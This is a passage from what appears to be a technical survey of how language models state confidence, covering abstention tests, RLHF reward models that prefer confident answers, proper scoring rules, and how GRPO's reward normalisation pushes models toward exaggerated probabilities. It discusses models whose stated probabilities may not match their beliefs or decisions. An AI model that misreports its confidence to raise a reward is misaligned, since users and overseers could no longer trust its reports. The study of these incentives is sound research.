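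GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty did. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The other three models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

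To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activations while it processed a question. They calculated the difference between its average activations on questions where it was confident and on those where it wasn't, then added this difference to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence. Gemma abstained 28% of the time without any change, 66.5% with the largest change towards low confidence, and 7% with the largest change towards high confidence. However, the researchers had chosen the confident examples by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. The changes may therefore have partly affected the abstention option directly, as well as the model's estimate of being right.

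A model can be more likely to abstain when it is unsure and still not change how certain it must be before answering when the penalty changes, so these results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues also made abstention prominent by advising the model to be safe, as Moon did with the added line, and the questions were of a different kind.

### Applying a rule to a known probability

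Moon told the model the probability that its earlier answer was correct, so that the result would depend as little as possible on the model's own estimate. In the same prompt, Moon showed the model that answer, gave it the threshold rule, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. Moon measured responsiveness on a scale from 0, for a model that ignores the threshold, to 1, for one that follows the rule exactly. The 12 small models averaged 0.037.

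The models did better, at 0.182, when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question or answer. The Tulu 3 models scored between 0.30 and 0.51 with this prompt, but at most 0.05 when it included one of their own answers. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models seem to have given their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. The OLMo 3 models relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so their failure is better evidence that they didn't apply the threshold to it.

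Being able to apply the rule to a supplied number isn't enough either. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the version with its own answers, though that test had only 20 questions. Yet when it had to judge its own chance of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

Kumaran and colleagues got a stronger response from larger models by spelling out the procedure. Their prompt told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence silently, compare it with a stated threshold, and then answer or abstain. The prompt gave the threshold instead of a penalty, so the model didn't have to work it out. As the threshold rose from 0 to 100%, GPT-4o abstained more often, and the threshold and the model's earlier confidence affected abstention about equally.

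GPT-4o still didn't follow the instruction closely. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the same prompt, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore reflect a well-chosen prompt, and a typical one would probably achieve less.

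Moon also describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which leading models came closer to the best policy when the prompt presented the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. A client who wants a model to respect a penalty therefore has reason to ask for its confidence first, then weigh it against the penalty in a second prompt or in ordinary code.

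### Whether a stated probability is a belief

Another difficulty with applying a scoring rule to a model's stated probabilities is that the number it writes may not express a belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a particular condition. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each. They ran GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort and asked every question five times.

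One version of the prompt included a notice that answers would be scored by Brier loss. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers with and without the notice differed by about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. For Llama, they differed by substantially more. A model that was already reporting its belief had no reason to change its answer under this rule. But a model that ignored the notice wouldn't have changed its answer either, so the stable results don't show that GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 took the scoring into account. Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, found that a similar notice led several models to report exactly 50%.

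Yamin and colleagues also compared the stated probabilities with decisions. They gave the model the same case in a separate conversation, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose it states a 30% probability for 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in 20 of them. If the 30% reflects all the model's information about who is ill, the condition should be equally common among those 20 and the other 80. If it is more common among the 20, the decisions reflect information missing from the stated probability.

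All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed this test, but the stronger models' stated probabilities left out only a modest amount of information. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama. For DeepSeek-R1, the margin of error included no reduction.

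A second test checked whether the model was more likely to treat the condition as present when it stated a higher probability. It clearly was in 9 of the 16 combinations, and it clearly violated the pattern in only one, Llama on fever. Neither test requires assumptions about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, which is useful because researchers can't pay a model and can't be sure that it treats points in a prompt as worth having.

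Passing both tests would show only that the model's decisions are consistent with its stated beliefs. A model that misreported its beliefs and chose its decisions to match would also pass.

A model may also not have a single belief about each question. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the model to rate its answer in words. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other. A difference between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities is therefore not enough to show that the model has misreported.

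### An untested prediction

None of these experiments used an improper rule or capped the loss. Under both the abstention rule and the Brier notice, the honest reply has the best expected score, so the experiments can't show whether a model would misreport to improve its score.

Suppose a model states 70% when the prompt says nothing about scoring. If it then responded perfectly to a stated rule, its report would change as follows:

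| Rule in the prompt | Best report for a belief of 70% |
|---|---|
| Brier loss | 70% |
| Absolute error | 100% |
| Brier loss capped at 0.64 | 100% |
| Cube of the error | 60% |
| Brier loss, doubled if the claim is false | 54% |

The prompts could be almost identical apart from the formula. If merely mentioning a score made the model more cautious, its reports should fall by similar amounts under all five rules. If the model instead calculated the best report for each rule, it would raise its report under two of them and lower it under another two. An experimenter could also supply the 70% probability, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns, so that any other report would be a response to the scoring rather than a different estimate.

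## Training a model on its stated confidence

A model that reads a scoring rule in its prompt has to work out which report would score best. Training removes the need to work this out, because it reinforces whichever reports score well, including misreports if the rule is improper.

### What takes the place of belief

The forecaster has a belief about rain before she reads the client's formula. The nearest equivalent for a model is the accuracy it could predict from the information available to it. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of history and geography questions, and gets 95% of the history questions and 45% of the geography questions right. If it can use the subject to predict its accuracy, its best reports under the Brier rule are 95% and 45%, with an average loss of 0.15. If it can't, its best report is 70% for every question, with an average loss of 0.21. Both sets of reports are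 honest by the standard of a proper rule, but the first is more useful.

The answer the model has just written is part of that information. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, asked a trained model for its confidence before the answer instead of after it. Its ECE, averaged over five sets of questions, rose from 0.11 to 0.18. (Some of the difference may be due to the unfamiliar order, since the model had trained with the answer first.)

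The analogy with the forecaster is imperfect because training changes the model's parameters, so it can improve the model's ability to detect its own errors as well as change what it reports. If a model states 95% before training and 70% afterwards, we can't tell whether it already had an estimate of 70% and misreported it, or had no such estimate before training.

Training can reinforce only the reports that a model sometimes produces, whereas a forecaster can consider a report she has never made. On average, the push towards a number is proportional to the number's current probability multiplied by the difference between its expected score and the model's average score. A model that writes "50%" once in 10,000 responses will therefore move towards it very slowly, even if 50% is the best report.

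### Rewards that ignore honest confidence

Much of the reinforcement learning that improves models' reasoning uses a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on the model's confidence. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper as a score for stated confidence, because every number earns the same reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise calculates a penalty of zero for any miscalibration. Training reinforces whatever confidence accompanies a right answer, whether it is "95%" or "20%". The stated confidence can still change, by chance or because the same parameters produce both the answer and the number.

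Training a model only on correctness pushes its internal probabilities towards certainty, even though it gives the model no reason to write a high number for its confidence. Suppose a model chooses between options A and B, picking A with probability p, on questions where A is right 70% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is the linear score. This is highest when the model always chooses A.

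Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a small change that fixes this, which they credit to an open reimplementation of another company's training method. The change subtracts the probability the model gave its chosen option from the reward of 1 or 0. If p is 90% in the example, choosing A earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and choosing B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training lowers p. At 70%, both choices earn zero on average and p stops moving. The expected update is exactly half the update from minimizing the Brier loss directly.

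*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO with a correctness-only reward raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The linear score explains this rise if the confidence comes from token probabilities, but not if the model stated it.

Many chat models are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training favours responses that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects these scores. They took pairs containing a better and a worse response and attached a random confidence to each response, from 7 to 10 for high or from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were identical except for this number, the reward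 models consistently gave the more confident one a higher score, even if it was the worse response in its original pair. When the worse response had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the worse response scored higher much more often than it did before the numbers were added.

If a reward rises with the stated confidence whether the answer is right or wrong, a model maximizes it by always reporting 100%, even when its belief is 1%. Under the linear score, the model would report 0% in that case, which is at least close to its belief.

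Leng and colleagues also compared two public models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models' stated confidence ranged over much of the scale before training but stayed mostly at the top afterwards. A reward model's preference for high confidence scores may not directly cause this overconfidence, though. In their own training runs, ordinary RLHF made calibration worse even though none of the prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model would have seen few scores to favour. The reward model may also have favoured confident wording, which the test with attached scores doesn't measure.

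They proposed two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The second removes the stated confidence s from the response, gets a score r for what is left, and compares r with a running average r̄. The reward is then

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − ½)

This is linear in s, so the best report is 100% if the response's expected score is above average and 0% if it is below. The second remedy therefore brings back the linear score's incentive to exaggerate. It also depends on how the response compares with others instead of on whether it is correct. Both remedies still improved on ordinary RLHF. On school mathematics problems, the first lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

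Later results suggest that the problem wasn't limited to those models. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Before this training, a model flagged 67.8% of its errors when checking its work, and afterwards it flagged about 45%. This may be because the training always marked one response as correct, which taught the model to be confident in general.

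*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a task about authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. This result comes from a single unusual task and doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. The paper also cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while preference training and GRPO tend to produce overconfidence.

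### Scoring the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A client who wants honest confidence can reward it with a proper rule. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this in Rewarding Doubt with the log score. The model first answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, which the training program divides by 10 to get p. The reward is ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The program first clips p to between 0.001 and 0.999, so a 10 counts as 99.9%. It then rescales the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't affect the best report. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the clipping for a wrong answer at full confidence, but the main text includes it.)

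When the model can choose from only eleven reports, the one with the best expected score is not always the one nearest its chance of being right. A 10 is scored as 99.9%, and the log rule penalizes an error at that level so heavily that the model should write 10 only if its chance of being right is above 97.8%. It should write 9 if that chance is between 85.5% and 97.8%.

During training, the model generates the answer in one step and its confidence in another. The program treats the answer as fixed text and applies the reward only to the confidence. If the reward also shaped the answer, the model could get the top score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. Fixing the answer removes that incentive, but training could still affect accuracy because both steps use the same parameters. In practice, accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 63.1% of the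 trivia questions in TriviaQA both before and after training. For four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the change ranged from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.4.

ConfTuner uses the Brier score and, in its basic form, doesn't sample the confidence at all. When the model is about to write a number, it has a probability w of writing each possible level. For levels from 0 to N, the loss is

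Σ wᵢ (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. They prove that its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its chance of being right.

The proof follows from the Brier loss. If the chance of being right is q, writing level i has an expected loss of q(1 − q) + (i/N − q)². The tokenized score is a weighted average of these losses, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the level nearest q. With levels from 0 to 9, a perfectly trained model that is 70% likely to be right would therefore put all its weight on 6, which stands for 67% confidence.

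For a fixed answer, the tokenized score equals the average Brier loss that reinforcement learning would estimate by sampling. Computing it exactly removes the sampling noise, but training still pushes the model only weakly towards numbers it rarely writes, because each number's effect on the loss is weighted by its current probability.

Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They found 2,000 questions with one answer each were enough, and training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Each run of Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one processor of the same type. The trained models' accuracy was usually within a few points of the original models', but Ministral 8B's fell from 67.7% to 62.0% on StrategyQA, a test of implicit reasoning, and rose from 37.8% to 43.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.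 For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also had to add a second loss to keep its text close to the original model's. Without it, the model sometimes omitted its confidence or repeated itself.

### Lower confidence or better judgment

A model that states 98% confidence and is right 63% of the time can improve its expected calibration error (ECE) by lowering every stated confidence. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to see whether the model has also become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Lowering every stated confidence while keeping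 their order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

| Method and model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (same as training) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| | MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA (same as training) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
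| | Average of four others | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA (same as training) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| | Average of four others | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | HotpotQA (same as training) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| | Average of four others | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A general lowering of stated confidence could explain the whole fall in ECE on the training tasks. A program that wrote "63%" beside every TriviaQA answer would have an ECE of about zero. A program could also replace each number the model states with the share of right answers at that number, as Foster and Hart's client does, and keep whatever separation the model already had between right and wrong answers. ConfTuner had nearly this effect on Llama on HotpotQA, where the ECE fell by more than 90% but the AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. Ministral's AUROC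 rose from 0.52 to 0.79, so its stated confidence also became much more informative.

Rewarding Doubt made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, probably mostly by teaching the model to express information it already had. Before training, the model's answer-token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.78, and a separate classifier that used its internal activations reached 0.82. Its stated confidence gave only 0.59, partly because it was 8 or higher most of the time, which left many right and wrong answers tied.

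The gains are smaller on new tasks. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the trained model's ECE fell to 0.11, but its AUROC was 0.66, so wrong answers often had higher confidence than right ones. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC improved but the ECE didn't. The model was right 71.6% of the time, so if its ECE of 0.293 had come entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence would have been just above 100%, which is impossible. Training therefore seems to have made its stated confidence too low on at least some questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants likewise raised their confidence too little on easier questions.

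Stated confidence transferred better to other datasets than the separate classifier did. On TriviaQA, the classifier had a slightly lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt, but its AUROC was only 0.54 on CommonsenseQA and 0.55 on MedQA.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared it with the version trained on HotpotQA. On mathematics, both had an AUROC of 0.70, but the ECE was 0.08 after training on mathematics and 0.13 after training on HotpotQA. The ability to recognize errors carried over from HotpotQA to mathematics, but the right overall level of confidence carried over less well. In the other direction, the model trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, below the original model's 0.69.

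The skill also draws on more than self-knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, its ratings had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (0.10 versus 0.16) and a slightly higher AUROC. The Llama model had presumably learned something about which questions are hard or which answers look doubtful, and this is useful regardless of which model wrote the answer.

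A proper reward can also fail to improve separation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training whose reward also depended on stated confidence lowered the ECE but left the reports concentrated on a few high numbers. The model mostly changed how often it used each of them. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, but its average confidence changed by only 9.7%. Numbers that the model almost never writes get little reinforcement, so it may need to learn to use the whole scale before it is trained with the scoring rule.

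Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method, Rewarding Doubt, with Leng and colleagues' two remedies on TriviaQA. The remedies had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 and AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, much worse than Rewarding Doubt's. Rewarding Doubt had the advantage of training on questions from the same dataset, but the results still suggest that correcting a reward model's bias doesn't by itself produce usable probabilities.

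### Penalties based on token probabilities

Some methods that claim to penalize overconfidence never ask the model for a number. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, propose one called ACE (Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty). It compares the probability of each wrong response under the current model with its probability under a reference model, usually the one from before training. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the tokens, is c. ACE multiplies the usual penalty for a wrong response by

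1 + α·ln(1 + eᶜ)

where α sets the strength and is normally 1. A wrong response that is as likely as before gets 1.69 times the usual penalty. If its tokens have become 7.4 times as likely on average, c is 2 and the multiplier is 3.13. If they have become a twentieth as likely, it is 1.05.

ACE defines confidence, c, as how much more likely training has made a response. A wrong response can count as overconfident even if it is very unlikely, as long as it was even less likely before training. Two wrong responses with the same c get the same penalty, even if one states 20% confidence and the other states 99%. ACE therefore does not directly train the model to state honest probabilities.

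Xu and colleagues designed ACE for a different problem, which is that training only on correctness can make a model repeat a few lines of reasoning and stop finding others. On the MATH-500 problems, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a single attempt from 63.0% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 93.5% to 91.3%. With ACE, the figures were 74.2% and 94.3%. Neither figure measures stated confidence, so a model could improve on both while stating 99% confidence in every answer.

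## How the training algorithm can change the incentive

A strictly proper reward is highest on average when the model reports honestly. But training leads the model to that report only if the updates follow the average reward. In the usual form of GRPO they don't, because GRPO first rescales the rewards by an amount that depends on the outcome. A model trained on the log score can therefore learn to state 99% for events that happen 70% of the time.

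This is easiest to see when a model forecasts an outside event such as rain, because every response to the question is then scored against the same outcome.

### From rewards to updates

For each question, GRPO works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 16, each stating a probability.
2. The reward function scores every response against the outcome.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
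4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are.
5. The update makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the result.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group give a probability of 70% while the other half give 90%. The reward is the negative Brier loss.

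| | If it happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 70%, after subtracting the mean | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 90%, after subtracting the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| 70%, after dividing as well | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 90%, after dividing as well | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the mean is harmless because it shifts every reward in the group equally, so the honest report keeps its average lead of 0.04. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove that the average update keeps its direction. It shrinks because each response's own reward is included in the mean, and in a group of four it is three quarters of its full size. Ye and colleagues prove the same for events with more than two outcomes.

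Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores reverses the incentive. Before the division, a 90% report scores 0.08 better than a 70% report if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't, and the larger penalty makes exaggeration lower the expected score. But the standard deviation is also four times as large when the event doesn't happen (0.16 against 0.04), so after the division the gap is 2 either way. The 90% report then has the higher expected score because it does better seven times out of ten.

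In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores preserves only which response scored higher, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. This creates the same incentive as when two forecasters compete for a single prize, where both do best by exaggerating.

### The tilted target

Ye and colleagues work out which probability the updates favour when the groups are large. For a yes/no event, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average update is the one that an undistorted algorithm would make for an event with probability

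(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

The formula leaves out a tiny constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The target equals q only if the two standard deviations are equal. Suppose q is 0.7, σ₁ is 0.2 and σ₀ is 0.6. Then 0.7/0.2 is 3.5 and 0.3/0.6 is 0.5, so the target is 3.5/(3.5 + 0.5), or 0.875.

If a client counted losses on claims that turn out false only a third as much as losses on claims that turn out true, an otherwise honest forecaster who knew the formula would also report 87.5%. Her readers could correct for this weighting because it is fixed and known. In GRPO, the weighting varies from question to question and changes as the model learns.

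The division also cancels any multiplier the designer chose on purpose. If the designer doubles every reward for one outcome, the standard deviation for that outcome doubles too, so the divided results don't change. For example, doubling the Brier loss on false claims should lower the best report for a 70% belief to 54%, but under GRPO with division, it would have practically no effect on training when all the responses in a group share an outcome.

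### Why the exaggeration feeds on itself

The standard deviations depend on the reports the model currently makes, so the target moves as the model moves. Bereket and Leskovec examined three distributions of reports for an event with a 70% chance. Under the Brier reward, the formula gives these targets:

| Current reports | σ₁ | σ₀ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 70% |
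| Most common around 70% | 0.118 | 0.193 | 79% |
| Almost all above 90% | 0.0016 | 0.037 | 98% |

If a model starts with no idea of the probability, training first pushes its reports in the right direction. Once the reports gather around 70%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for exaggerating more than the bonus for it. This pushes the reports higher, which increases the imbalance.

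As the reports in a group get closer together, the reward approaches a straight line that rises with the report if the event happens and falls if it doesn't. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the two lines equally steep. In the limit, a report one standard deviation above the group's average gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the average is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is the same incentive as under the linear score, where a forecaster who thinks the event is more than 50% likely does best by reporting 100%.

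The argument works for any smooth, strictly proper rule whose rewards have a definite slope at the current reports. It supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that GRPO causes overconfidence under strictly proper rules in general. It also implies that training would barely correct a model that states 80% for the toss of a fair coin, because 2q − 1 is zero when q is 0.5.

### Two experiments with and without the division

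Bereket and Leskovec first tested a minimal model on invented data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, drew a true probability for each category at random, and used it to generate yes/no answers. The model learned separately for each category which of 99 probabilities to report, from 1% to 99%. Its reward was the log score.

With the division, the model ended up stating 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below 50%. This is as close as the 99 available reports allow to the best policy under the linear score. Without the division, the model's reports closely matched the true probabilities.

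They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to predict the results of real laboratory experiments. The experiments used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of one gene at a time in human cells. The model had to give the probability, from 1% to 99%, that a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The test questions were about genes it hadn't seen in training.

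| Measure | Task | GRPO | GRPO without division | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Invented data | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| ECE | CRISPR | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| AUROC | Invented data | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC | CRISPR | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | Invented data | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy | CRISPR | 67% | 68% | 67% | 68% |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a reward predicted by a second trained model. Neither divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

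Accuracy here means how often the outcome was the one the model thought more likely, so a report of 99% counts the same as one of 60%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The AUROC fell because the exaggerated reports no longer distinguished between some different probabilities. On the invented data, a category with a true probability of 55% got the same report as one with 95%.

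The CRISPR figure for ordinary GRPO comes from a model that trained for too long. Its reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same point as the other models to see where it would end up. Stopping at the highest validation reward would probably have produced a less overconfident model. A validation reward that keeps falling is also a useful warning that either the model is overfitting or the algorithm is probably not following the expected reward.

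GRPO and PPO also limit how far repeated updates on one batch of responses can change the model. When the researchers tightened or loosened this limit in tests on the invented data, calibration barely changed, with or without the division.

### Forecasts of real events

Ye and colleagues tested the division on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searches an archive of news articles before it forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market, and most had more than two possible outcomes. The researchers trained the model with a Brier reward and with a log reward, each with and without the division, and scored 3,188 forecasts from each of the four versions. The Brier loss in the table sums over the possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

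| Training reward | Brier loss with division | Brier loss without | Unusable replies with division | Unusable replies without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

An unusable reply counted as a loss of 2. These penalties account for about half the difference between the two models trained on the Brier reward, but none of the difference between the two trained on the log reward. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that both models in a pair had completed properly, the division still made the scores significantly worse under both rewards. The share of forecasts that ranked the right outcome first didn't differ significantly.

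Under Murphy's decomposition, most of the harm was to reliability and little was to resolution. The models trained with the division had become overconfident in the outcomes they rated most likely, but could still distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones about as well. The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training on the log score with the division appears to have made its forecasts worse.

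With the division removed and training extended to its best checkpoint, the model's loss fell to 0.626. Most of the improvement came from the probabilities it stated. When the trained and untrained versions forecast from the same articles, the trained version's loss was about 0.06 lower. Switching a model from the articles the untrained version had found to those the trained version had found lowered its loss by only 0.011 to 0.016.

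Ye and colleagues emphasize that dividing by the standard deviation does not always cause overconfidence. It sharpens a forecast if the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, but with three or more outcomes they may not. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The target is then 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter than the true distribution and ranks the wrong outcome as most likely. In their own runs, the forecasts did become too sharp. The formula applies only roughly to those runs, because it assumes that every response in a group starts from the same evidence, while these models had searched separately and read different articles.

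### What earlier forecasting models used

Some developers had already dropped the division from GRPO because of how their models behaved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier reward to train a model with 14 billion parameters on yes/no questions from Polymarket. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share outside that range was 7.9%.

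Extreme forecasts can be right, so these percentages don't measure overconfidence by themselves. The model's explanations are better evidence of it. When asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then reported 0.000. It gave another event a probability of 1 while writing that it might be missing something. Turtel and colleagues blamed the division, which they said shrinks the rare, large penalties that should teach a model to be careful. Bereket and Leskovec later analysed this mechanism.

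Their main results come from two methods that don't divide, tested on 1,265 new questions:

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's mean. Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model released in 2024, but less well calibrated than the market.

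The researchers warn that removing the division can make training more sensitive to outliers. Without further safeguards, their model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, and they added penalties for such text when they trained on more data. The Brier loss limits outliers to some extent, because no single reward can be worse than −1. A developer who wants smaller updates can also divide every reward by the same constant, which leaves the best report unchanged.

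OpenForecaster (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out the division. The model answers open questions in its own words and states a confidence u. Ye and colleagues give its reward as 2 − (1 − u)² for a right answer and −u² for a wrong one. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, and it has no incentive to answer wrong on purpose, since a wrong answer scores at most 0 and a right one at least 1.

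When Ye and colleagues applied this method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier loss rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on the Polymarket questions but fell from 0.612 to 0.583 on another set. A sound update evidently does not guarantee better probabilities. The comparison also put OpenForecaster at a disadvantage, because it had trained on fixed extracts from articles and searched less than the untrained model when it had to find its own. It stated a probability for only one answer, so Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other answers.

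Other projects also report gains from training on real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with proper scoring rules, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent trained with GRPO and the Brier reward on questions about events that hadn't yet happened. Over eight days of training, the agent's forecasts improved on a fixed set of 500 questions.

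Extreme forecasts can have other causes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, and suggests stopping early. One reason is that a model that has memorized how an old question turned out scores best under any proper rule by reporting 0% or 100%, and it may then make extreme forecasts on new questions too. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed their model each question only once. But repetition alone doesn't have to produce extreme forecasts. The CRISPR models went through their data up to 16 times, and those trained without the division stayed well calibrated on new genes.

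### When responses affect one another's rewards

Stating confidence in one's own answers differs slightly from forecasting rain, because some responses in a group may be right and others wrong. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. If it gives the same answer to a question every time, the responses in a group are either all right or all wrong, and the division distorts the stated confidence just as it does for forecasts.

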